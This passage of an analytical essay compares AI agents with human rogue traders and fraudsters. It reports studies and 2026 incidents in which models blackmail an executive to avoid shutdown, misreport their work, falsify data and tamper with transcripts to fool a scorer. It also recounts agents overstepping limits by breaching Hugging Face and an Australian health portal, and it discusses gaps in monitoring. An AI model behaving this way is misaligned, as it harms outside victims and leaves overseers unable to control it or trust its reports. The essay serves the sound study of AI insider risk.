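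Apollo designed the experiment to bring out misconduct, which still did not occur in every run. The experiment showed that a model could deceive the people it worked for in this way, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work. It also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### Sixteen models in invented companies

In June 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a broader study of 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email at a fictional company, could read all the company's correspondence, and could send messages without approval. Its assigned goal was harmless, such as a vague instruction to serve American interests.

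In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. The researchers recorded whether it threatened to expose him. In a second scenario, the model worked for a military contractor and had the chance to pass secret blueprints to an outsider. The researchers also varied the motive. Some models faced replacement, and others learned that the company's new direction conflicted with their assigned goal.

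All 16 models misbehaved in some form, according to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the study. Manabat reports that most committed blackmail at high rates, and that many at least sometimes leaked sensitive information when their goal conflicted with the company's. In a more extreme scenario, some models let a fictional executive die.

In control runs with neither the threat nor the conflict of goals, the models behaved ethically. Either one alone could lead to misconduct. An instruction such as "do not blackmail" made the misconduct less common but did not eliminate it.

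The main objection is that the models had few other choices. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tried to write prompts implying that the harmful act was the model's only way to protect its goals. DLA Piper adds that a model tends to use whatever details it receives. Mentioning an affair in the inbox encourages blackmail, much as a gun mentioned in a story usually gets fired. On this view, the model was continuing a familiar story about a rogue AI.

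The control runs do not answer this objection, because they removed the reason to misbehave without adding a better option. A stronger control would keep the threat of shutdown and add such an option, for example a director who could postpone the shutdown if the model wrote to her. If most models then wrote to the director, that would suggest the blackmail had more to do with the script than with the models.

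The point about stories is less reassuring for a firm, because a model might still send a blackmail email when a real situation resembles a novel, and real inboxes also contain affairs and redundancies. However, the rates come from scenarios that researchers designed to leave the models few options, so a firm cannot use them to estimate how often its own email agent would threaten somebody.

The blackmail was also open misconduct, because the model announced it to an executive who could have reported it. Leaking blueprints is closer to what the insiders in the earlier cases did, because a model would have to hide the leak to continue. The study measured whether models leaked the blueprints but did not test whether they could keep the leak secret.

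### Workplace tests with a safe way out

Developers now publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested the model and what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes workplace tests that avoid the main weakness of the 2025 study. OpenAI placed its models in simulated programs for email, messaging, sales and project management. The instructions were ambiguous, some files or accounts were easy to confuse, and the permission rules were complicated, but every task could be completed safely.

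OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often runs ended badly with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
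| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy removed four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. Most of them were therefore probably more like the actions of a hasty employee than determined attempts to misuse the firm's money, because a rogue trader does not stop when reminded to ask first. The table counts only broken rules and does not record whether the models lied about them.

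The system card also describes tests for false reports. In one, OpenAI gave the models coding tasks and checked whether their final messages misrepresented the work, for example by claiming to have run a check when they had not. Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task needed a search tool that was not working, and Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonesty, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

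These false reports conceal unfinished work. An employee who claims to have reconciled an account without opening it has not stolen anything, though he may hide a theft by someone else. The improvement has also been uneven. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next versions, in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

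To get closer to real work, OpenAI also reused 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had Astra or Sol produce a new final turn, and simulated the tools. A monitoring system graded each result for misconduct from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra at level 3 or above 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted an automated helper to fix failing code checks every hour. Astra gave the helper far broader permissions than the job required and turned off the approval requirement.

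Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, which makes it the grade closest to a long-running fraud. Neither model received a level 4 flag. But each model added only one turn to an existing conversation, so the test could not have shown a plan carried out over weeks. Likewise, a grader who saw only one of Leeson's trades would have seen an ordinary purchase of Nikkei futures.

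### False labels and follow-up questions

Apollo also tested Astra before its release, and one of those tests produced a result closer to sustained concealment. In a simulated research project, Astra had to label data for a study of model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, and that Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 46%, but chance cannot account for the gap.

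In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of the models under study. Astra falsified no labels in these runs. At its earlier rate it would have done so about 34 times, so the explanation almost certainly prevented the falsification. A firm might find this somewhat reassuring, but a model that falsifies data until somebody explains why accuracy matters would still be poorly suited to keeping accounts.

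When Apollo then asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction of labels it had falsified earlier. As in the GPT-4 experiment three years before, a model broke a rule, hid the violation, and kept to its story when questioned, though the concealment still lasted only for a single conversation.

### Attacks on outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied a different kind of overreach. It tested whether Astra would attack outside targets during hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The internet was simulated, with other AI models producing the responses.

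In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), citing AISI's report of 28 September, reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

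The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. OpenAI, which published an earlier count by AISI, reports out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the attacks therefore seem to have come from reading a vague instruction too generously, though that is a weaker explanation for the two runs with more explicit instructions.

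Astra's deception in these runs was more elaborate than a false sentence in a report, because it took several steps that depended on one another. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and made useful contributions to their project to gain their trust before offering the malicious code. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

But the victims were outsiders, and Astra was often fairly open with its own user. It asked for permission to take certain actions 81% of the time, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Leeson did not ask London whether he could sell options, either. Astra's requests received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An agent that asks first gives the firm a chance to refuse, but only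 if a person reads the request.

Models other than Astra also break rules in these exercises. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

### Businesses that run for months

In a long-running fraud, false records build up over time, and the experiments so far were too short for that. Simulated businesses give them more time. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business over a long simulated period. It orders stock, sets prices and pays the running costs, and its score depends on how much the business is worth at the end.

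This scoring gives the model little reason to deceive the firm, because the simulation calculates the result itself and a false report to the owner would gain the model nothing. A model might raise its score by cheating customers or suppliers, but the firm would profit from that deception. Such a model would be closer to a manager who misleads outsiders than to Leeson or Crundwell.

Researchers could use a simulated business to test how long a model conceals something. The simulation would need an owner who reads monthly reports, records that the model does not control, and something the model has reason to hide, such as a loss from its own mistake. Researchers could then count the months before the model's reports contradicted the records. The result would be comparable to the fraud durations in ACFE's survey, but the researchers would know about every fraud, including those that nobody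 in the simulation detected.

Such a test would probably give a very different picture from experiments with one or two questions. Suppose that a model's false account survives any single check 95% of the time. After *n* checks, the chance that it is still intact is

0.95^*n*

With one check a month, the chance of remaining undetected is 54% after a year and 21% after two and a half years, about as long as Leeson's fraud lasted. With one check every trading day, the chance of remaining undetected for a year is less than 1 in 100,000. A model that can nearly always tell one lie without being caught could therefore be bad at sustaining a long fraud.

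The calculation assumes that every check is as hard as the last. A model might do better if it could predict the checks, as Leeson did at the end of each month, or if the checks only required it to explain itself. It might also do worse over time, because each new entry must agree with all the earlier false ones. A test of this kind would show which effect was stronger. The test would also have to involve more text than a model can take in at once, so the model would need to keep notes, which the researchers could read.

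### Whether models recognise the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as people do when they know an inspector is present. Researchers usually look for signs of such recognition in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the figure rose to 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

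How far this could distort a result depends on how common the recognition is:

observed rate = (share that recognise the test × their rate of misconduct) + (share that do not × their rate)

Suppose that a model recognised the test in half of its runs and never misbehaved in those. Its misconduct rate in the other half would then be twice the observed rate. Astra's 0.17% for false labels would become 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. But if Astra had recognised the test in 99% of its runs, including many where it never mentioned this in writing, the same 0.17% would be consistent with misconduct in 17% of the remaining runs.

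The written reasoning therefore gives only a minimum. Financial Express reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases in one set of OpenAI's tests, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Researchers therefore have less reason to treat Astra's reasoning as complete. Astra also showed still more signs of recognising tests, and thezvi writes that it is safe to assume future versions will always recognise them unless OpenAI changes course. That claim goes beyond the evidence, although the signs did increase between these versions.

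Reusing real tasks reduces the problem. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6% of cases. Among the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so visible awareness does not explain its advantage. The simulation was imperfect, though. Another model, asked to pick the real conversation from a pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, whereas guessing would have given 50%.

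Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Someone who would never rob a bank may do it in a video game. In AISI's experiment, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. OpenAI notes that if Astra attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

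A firm cannot assume a model is safe in real use just because it misbehaves only in simulations, since the model may mistake a real environment for a simulated one. OpenAI says that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their instructions.

For the comparison with insiders, an error that makes a model look better than it is matters more than one that makes it look worse. A model that recognises a test knows when it is being checked, as Leeson did at the end of each month, so a clean result is about as weak as evidence as his month-end accounts were.

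## AI agents that exceeded their authority in real organisations

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of real companies and at least one government. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) states that all the leading AI companies had incidents that year, and that every incident began with agents the companies were using internally. In the best-documented cases, the developer was training or testing the agent at the time. Comparing these cases with Leeson's or Crundwell's requires knowing what the agent was allowed to do, what it did, whose resources it used, whether it hid anything, and who found out and when.

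### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in this case belonged to OpenAI, and their target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had permission to attack one practice target and fetch a hidden piece of data from it as proof. It was supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI said in a technical report published in August that it had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show everything the models could do.

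Many of the 898 tasks were apparently impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. From 8 July they left notes for one another in a shared library of software packages that OpenAI had provided. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks but help the other agents.

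About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They gained control of some of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to METR, the main aim was to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that agents could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was not part of those tasks.

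The agents had no resources of their own. They ran on OpenAI's computers, used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and worked partly through a computer that a customer of another company had rented. The case is only partly an insider one, because OpenAI hosted the agents but the main victim was an outsider. Agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July some had administrator access to part of its research systems.

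Some agents tried to conceal what they had done. They assumed the scorer would read the record of their actions to check that they had solved the task in the intended way. At least 20% of the agents METR examined showed a clear interest in altering that record, and 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR noticed were small tests, but METR had to rely on AI tools to read so much material and could not rule out larger ones.

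In every case METR saw, the agents' reasoning about altering records concerned the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. It also wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts METR described, unless the two were describing different runs or different records. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool.

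Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a separate alarm in OpenAI's research systems started an investigation. The following day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins after the break-in. The two companies compared records and, nine days after the attack began, established that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

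### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of the behaviour that led to the attack. An agent in training left the first request for help in the software library on 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the library as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

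The agents' activity crashed the library late on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the library offline, restricted what agents could do there, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting such incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A day after the restart, agents found another way to leave each other messages.

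Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The alarm of 27 June resembles the Singapore exchange's letter to Barings in January 1995. In both cases, staff received a largely correct description of the problem weeks before the disaster and let the activity continue. Leeson offered Barings false explanations, whereas OpenAI's staff didn't need to be deceived and seem to have regarded the agents' behaviour as a technical nuisance.

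### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that it was in a training exercise on health data and government spending. It could read public information. When it requested data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, the portal blocked the request. The agent got around the block and opened files that were not public.

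An AI agent running on OpenAI's computers took data from an Australian government health portal. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Australian officials said the portal held only combined statistics. The agent is not known to have hidden anything.

The Australian government's systems did not detect the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on official emails and texts, reports that people at OpenAI had noted it by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing a general inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agency read the email a day later.

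Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that this had been a mistake. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

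OpenAI has since been searching its old records for similar incidents. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Presumably many of them, like Services Australia, had not noticed the incidents. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how hard developers look for them.

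### Other breaches during tests and training

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the company had set up the tests wrongly and that the incidents went back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. The models were probably meant to attack practice targets on Anthropic's computers and reached real ones because of the faulty set-up. One model released a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

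Pistillo and colleagues also cite a Reuters report of 18 September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known breakout by a Google model. Meta also said that its AI had hacked another company. Researchers at Transluce, which studies AI systems, found traces of agents' hacking attempts on urlquery.net, a website outside the developers' control. In October, Anthropic published a second report, which covered its internal use of its models as well as its tests.

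A later incident came to light much faster. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and had published an account by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI therefore discovered the incident within five days. It had promised closer monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, which may explain the speed, although one case is not enough to show that the monitoring had improved.

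### What caused the delays

In the two best-documented cases, the delays had little to do with concealment by the agents.

| Case | Period | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From the first note between agents until OpenAI staff noticed such notes | 14 | Nobody was looking |
| Hugging Face | From then until OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | 55 | Staff did not act on what they had seen |
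| Medicare | From the breach until OpenAI noted it | 55 | Nobody was looking |
| Medicare | From then until OpenAI told the Australian government | 29 | OpenAI wanted more facts |

The agents wrote their notes in a library that OpenAI ran, where staff could read them. Some agents falsified records of their actions, but an alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems still led the company to investigate. As with the fraud surveys, these are only the cases that were discovered, so they cannot show that agents rarely conceal things.

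The last row of the table describes OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach. Daiwa also waited weeks to tell the American authorities about Iguchi's losses, but its managers falsified records in the meantime, which nobody has accused OpenAI of doing. A victim that relies on the host institution to report a breach has to wait until the institution is ready to admit it.

### Agents doing ordinary work

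An agent under test is scored, sometimes on an impossible task, and its developer may have removed the safeguards that customers get. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the models had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If that result holds up, the Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to how often a firm's own agents would do something similar. But the Medicare agent was doing research of a kind that many customers might request, so its behaviour may be more relevant to them.

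METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR found 18 during its own evaluations, and companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, and most of those incidents seem to have happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely.

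None of the agents in METR's list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR compiled the list before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents put false entries into their transcripts. The steps they took to set up the falsification could still be seen in the same transcripts, so METR's conclusion may still hold, but only for firms that read them.

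A firm using coding agents is more likely to encounter smaller deceptions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, some from a public collection and some from the researchers' own organisation. In 1.8% of the public sessions, the agent seriously overstated its success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete. In 1.9%, it seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, a firm running 1,000 sessions a day would have about 19 sessions with weakened oversight daily. Each case might be trivial alone, but weaker review would make any later misconduct harder to find.

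### Google DeepMind's review of a million tasks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, looked for misconduct by its own coding agents. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe a prototype that reads the record of an agent's work afterwards, passes suspicious cases to people, and sorts them according to DeepMind's list of possible threats. DeepMind had analysed a million coding tasks by June 2026 and found that most of the flagged events did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood its instructions or been too eager to achieve the user's goal.

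The scale is impressive, but DeepMind published too little to show how reassuring the result is. Shah and Flynn do not say how many events the monitor flagged or what share of them "most" means. Of 1,000 flagged events, for example, 10 would need another explanation if 99% were harmless in intent, but 450 would if 55% were. They name three measures of a good monitor (the share of activity it covers, the share of misconduct it catches and the speed of the response) but give no results for any of them. Without the share of misconduct caught, nobody can estimate how many cases the monitor missed.

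The review also covered only coding tasks. People can disagree about an agent's motive even with the full record, and Shah and Flynn expect the agents' written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models learn to hide it. A monitor that checks one task at a time might also miss a scheme spread over many. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own agents, warns that agents could divide an attack into small steps that each look innocent.

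Calling an agent overeager offers limited reassurance, because it explains why the agent overstepped its authority but not how much damage it could do or whether it would admit a loss. Adoboli began his unauthorised trading mainly to earn profits for UBS, and a reviewer who saw only his early trades might have put them down to overeagerness too.

### Whether any agent has run a long secret scheme

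None of these incidents shows an AI agent secretly building up a firm's resources over months. Phuong and colleagues wrote that they knew of "no natural examples" of AI coherently pursuing aims such as running an unapproved copy of itself inside a company or sabotaging its research. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reported DeepMind's view that truly dangerous autonomous agents had not yet arrived. METR judged that some of the agents in its list had come close to what it would take to start a small unauthorised operation, but that keeping one going while people tried hard to shut it down seemed well beyond them.

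OpenAI's agents came closest to a lasting scheme. Each agent ran for a limited time, but the material it gathered could remain after it stopped. From 9 to 13 July the agents stored login details and other material in an outside account. On 19 July agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the library and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI also thinks that training had rewarded exchanging unauthorised messages and so made later agents more likely to do it.

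This went on for 69 days, counting from the first note on 12 May, longer than any single agent's run. It differed from Crundwell's fraud because the agents were trying to pass tests, OpenAI interrupted them at least once, and they do not seem to have been saving money or computing power for later use. The episode shows that unauthorised access can pass from one group of agents to another even if none of them has a long-term plan.

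The lack of a documented long-running case is weak evidence that none exists, partly because people read so little of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs went forward for further review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and roughly one in a million of all transcripts. A person is therefore very unlikely to come across a scheme that the monitors fail to flag.

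The automated monitoring has gaps too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* reports a trial inspection in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only work done through its coding tool, Claude Code. It also missed calls that agents made to other agents working under them. Developers do not publish what share of their agents' activity they monitor. They also decide for themselves which incidents to disclose in detail, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not report.

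There has also been little time for a long scheme to come to light. Suppose that agents had started secret schemes at a steady rate throughout 2026, and that firms caught them at the pace of ACFE's median fraud, half within 12 months. Averaged over all the starting dates, the share still hidden at the end of the year would be

1 ÷ (2 × ln 2) ≈ 0.72

With three such schemes, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.72³, or about 37%. With ten, it would be about 4%. Under these assumptions, the absence of known cases is fair evidence against dozens of schemes but weak evidence against two or three. The evidence would be weaker still if agents hid better than human thieves, or if a firm that caught one kept quiet.

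## How far the comparison carries over to AI systems

Nobody has documented an AI agent that deceived a firm for as long as Leeson or Crundwell did. People who expect this to happen argue from features that AI agents share with human insiders, so their argument is only as strong as the evidence that those features kept the insiders' frauds hidden.

### Rogue operators and insider risk

McCallum calls the danger a "Rogue Operator Threat" and worries less about any single error than about errors that grow because nobody notices them. McCallum takes the remedies from trading firms. A company could require a person's approval before an agent places more than ten orders in an hour and have employees cross-check the agent's work. It could also periodically erase the agent's memory or hand its work to a new agent, much as a bank sends a trader on leave.

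The hourly limit would do little against a slow fraud. An agent that placed ten orders an hour, day and night, could place 87,600 a year without anyone's approval. Cross-checking would work better, provided employees compared the agent's records with something the agent had not written. The cycle that McCallum describes continues because a trader who has hidden a loss must keep lying or lose his job, but McCallum does not explain what would make an agent keep inventing sales orders.

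Pistillo and colleagues, from Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argue that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, because models now have both authorised access and the ability to do harm with it. They add that the risk from AI may be higher, since most official programmes against insider threats apply only to people.

This is a fair description of the harm, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. It is less accurate about detection, because an agency could test a model with thousands of staged temptations, which no employee would tolerate. Pistillo and colleagues themselves recommend that agencies test each model in realistic versions of its job to see whether it misuses its access.

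### The objection about motive

Critics mostly object that an agent has no motive. *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026), an article from WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, accepts that agents resemble insiders because they have been given access. But programmes against human insiders look for signs such as debt, resentment or an approaching resignation, and agents show none of these. The article relies on Google DeepMind's finding that most of the events its monitor flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness.

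It also describes an agent that Anthropic used to investigate faults in its own software. The agent could read records and post messages but could not change code. During one fault it found the cause before a person arrived, so it asked another internal system, which could write code, for a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it took effect. The agent had gone beyond its task, but a programme designed to find disgruntled employees would not have detected this.

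ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, has answered this kind of objection by arguing that AI systems can cause a catastrophe without any motive if they have excessive permissions and poor oversight. The case of the American trading firm Knight Capital shows that this is possible. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software made millions of trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to meelod's *Useful Is Not Governable*. Automated emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but nobody had treated them as a warning.

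But Knight's software concealed nothing, and the firm stopped it within the hour. A long deception, by contrast, requires someone to keep the false story consistent. The objection about motive is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the risk of damage, but a much stronger reason to doubt that an agent would keep up a deception for two and a half years, as Leeson did.

An agent could still have a reason to continue a deception without greed or a grudge. Suppose Harbour Trading scores an agent on monthly sales growth, and the agent inflates the figure for March. April's true figure will then look like a fall, so the agent can protect its score only by inflating April too. This could happen only if the agent, or a successor with the same records and scoring, kept the job for months, because an agent that starts afresh for each task would have no earlier lie to protect.

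A person could also supply the motive. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety argument for an AI system with British government guidance on human insiders and found that the argument had overlooked harm that people and AI cause together, whether or not both know what they are doing. Kerviel's assistant entered some of his fictitious trades, perhaps without understanding them. An AI assistant could do the same for a dishonest trader and might be less likely than a colleague to talk about it. In the near future, this seems a more likely route to a long fraud than an AI agent with plans of its own.

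### Access and trust

Wide access makes concealment easier, especially when it includes the records that others would use as a check. Iguchi went undetected for eleven years because he both sold the securities and counted them. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, an essay on AI security, warns that security staff at AI companies often plan to treat AIs that do engineering work like outside customers, who can use only a few locked-down functions. According to the essay, these AIs will probably need the same broad access as human engineers.

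Some readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that a firm could grant an agent access for one task at a time, because an agent can ask for permission a thousand times, whereas a person would resign. This would be an advantage over human staff, but firms may not use it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe how employees accumulate access because nobody cancels their old permissions, and they expect the same to happen with AI systems. The repair at Anthropic also shows that limits on each agent are not enough if one agent can ask another to do what the first cannot.

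Leeson's reported profits persuaded Barings to leave him alone, and an agent could gain similar trust through accurate work. Martin and Mercer suggest that people may miss one very damaging lie from a model that is usually right. If one in every 1,000 of an agent's reports is false, an employee who reads 20 a day will see a false one about once every 50 working days, and will probably be skimming long before then. A new copy of the model may also inherit this trust on its first day, whereas Leeson had to build his reputation at Barings.

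### Supervisors and records

Managers at Barings did not understand arbitrage well enough to see that Leeson's profits were too high. The managers of an AI agent may have even less to judge by, which would make concealment easier. Someone who knows the business can estimate what arbitrage should earn, but there is no such benchmark for an agent that finishes a month's programming overnight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities of publicly available models are getting harder to measure.

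The blogger meelod raises a related objection to any comparison with finance. A limit on a trader's position is clear, and trading losses appear in dollars, but the harm from a biased hiring tool or a misleading medical summary may be slow and hard to price. This is a good reason not to copy trading firms' controls directly, but it also makes concealment look like a worse problem. Leeson had to keep asking London for cash because the exchange collected his losses every day, while an agent that gave slightly distorted advice would not need to make requests for money that could expose it.

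Agents also often write the records that people use to judge them, as McCallum's invented sales orders show. This helps them as it helped Iguchi, who forged the statements his inspectors read. The remedy in both cases is to check the records with an outside party, for example by asking the customer whether an order exists.

Outsiders who assess an AI company face the same difficulty. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they could not have found a problem that the company had missed. METR had much fuller access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private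 data.

### Punishment and a private life

Human insiders hide partly because they fear dismissal and prison. *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, an essay from Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI, argues that a scheming AI would be just as reluctant to be caught, because its developer could then act against it. A commenter on the earlier security essay argued that current agents have nothing to gain from behaving well and nothing to lose from behaving badly. That is probably true of an agent with no aims beyond its task, but Redwood Research's argument applies to a system that wants something its developer could take away.

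The law punishes companies, not their AI agents. The Week (2026) reports that European regulators treat a group of cooperating agents as a single system when assigning liability, and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the July attack. Legal pressure gives companies a reason to watch their agents but does not deter the agents.

Leeson kept lying partly to avoid punishment. A firm could remove that motive for an AI agent by letting it report mistakes without penalty, which should make long concealment less common. But if developers retrained a model every time it admitted an error, they might accidentally teach it to stop admitting errors.

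An agent also has no life outside work. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that human spies can plan at home, use their own computers and meet accomplices, whereas a company can monitor a model whenever it runs. Crundwell paid for her horses from a bank account that Dixon did not know about. An agent would need a similar place to keep whatever it took, and would have to hide that too. Having no private life therefore makes long concealment harder, but the firm also loses one clue to fraud, which is an employee living beyond their salary.

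### Speed

An AI agent can keep false records up to date more easily than a person can. Kerviel had to cancel each fictitious trade before somebody tried to confirm it, so he risked being caught if he took a holiday. An agent could replace such trades in seconds at any hour.

An AI agent's speed also makes the length of a scheme a poor measure of how serious it is. Iguchi's alleged 30,000 unauthorised transactions took him eleven years, but an agent might record that many in a day. Ponemon Institute research cited by WorkOS found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and an agent could do great harm in that time.

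However, an agent that works faster also produces more evidence. If each false entry carries some risk of discovery, making 30,000 in a day is riskier than making fifty in a week. Fast trading can also produce losses too large to hide, as it did at Knight Capital. An agent would therefore benefit most from speed if it made few false entries and worked fast only to keep them consistent.

### Many copies

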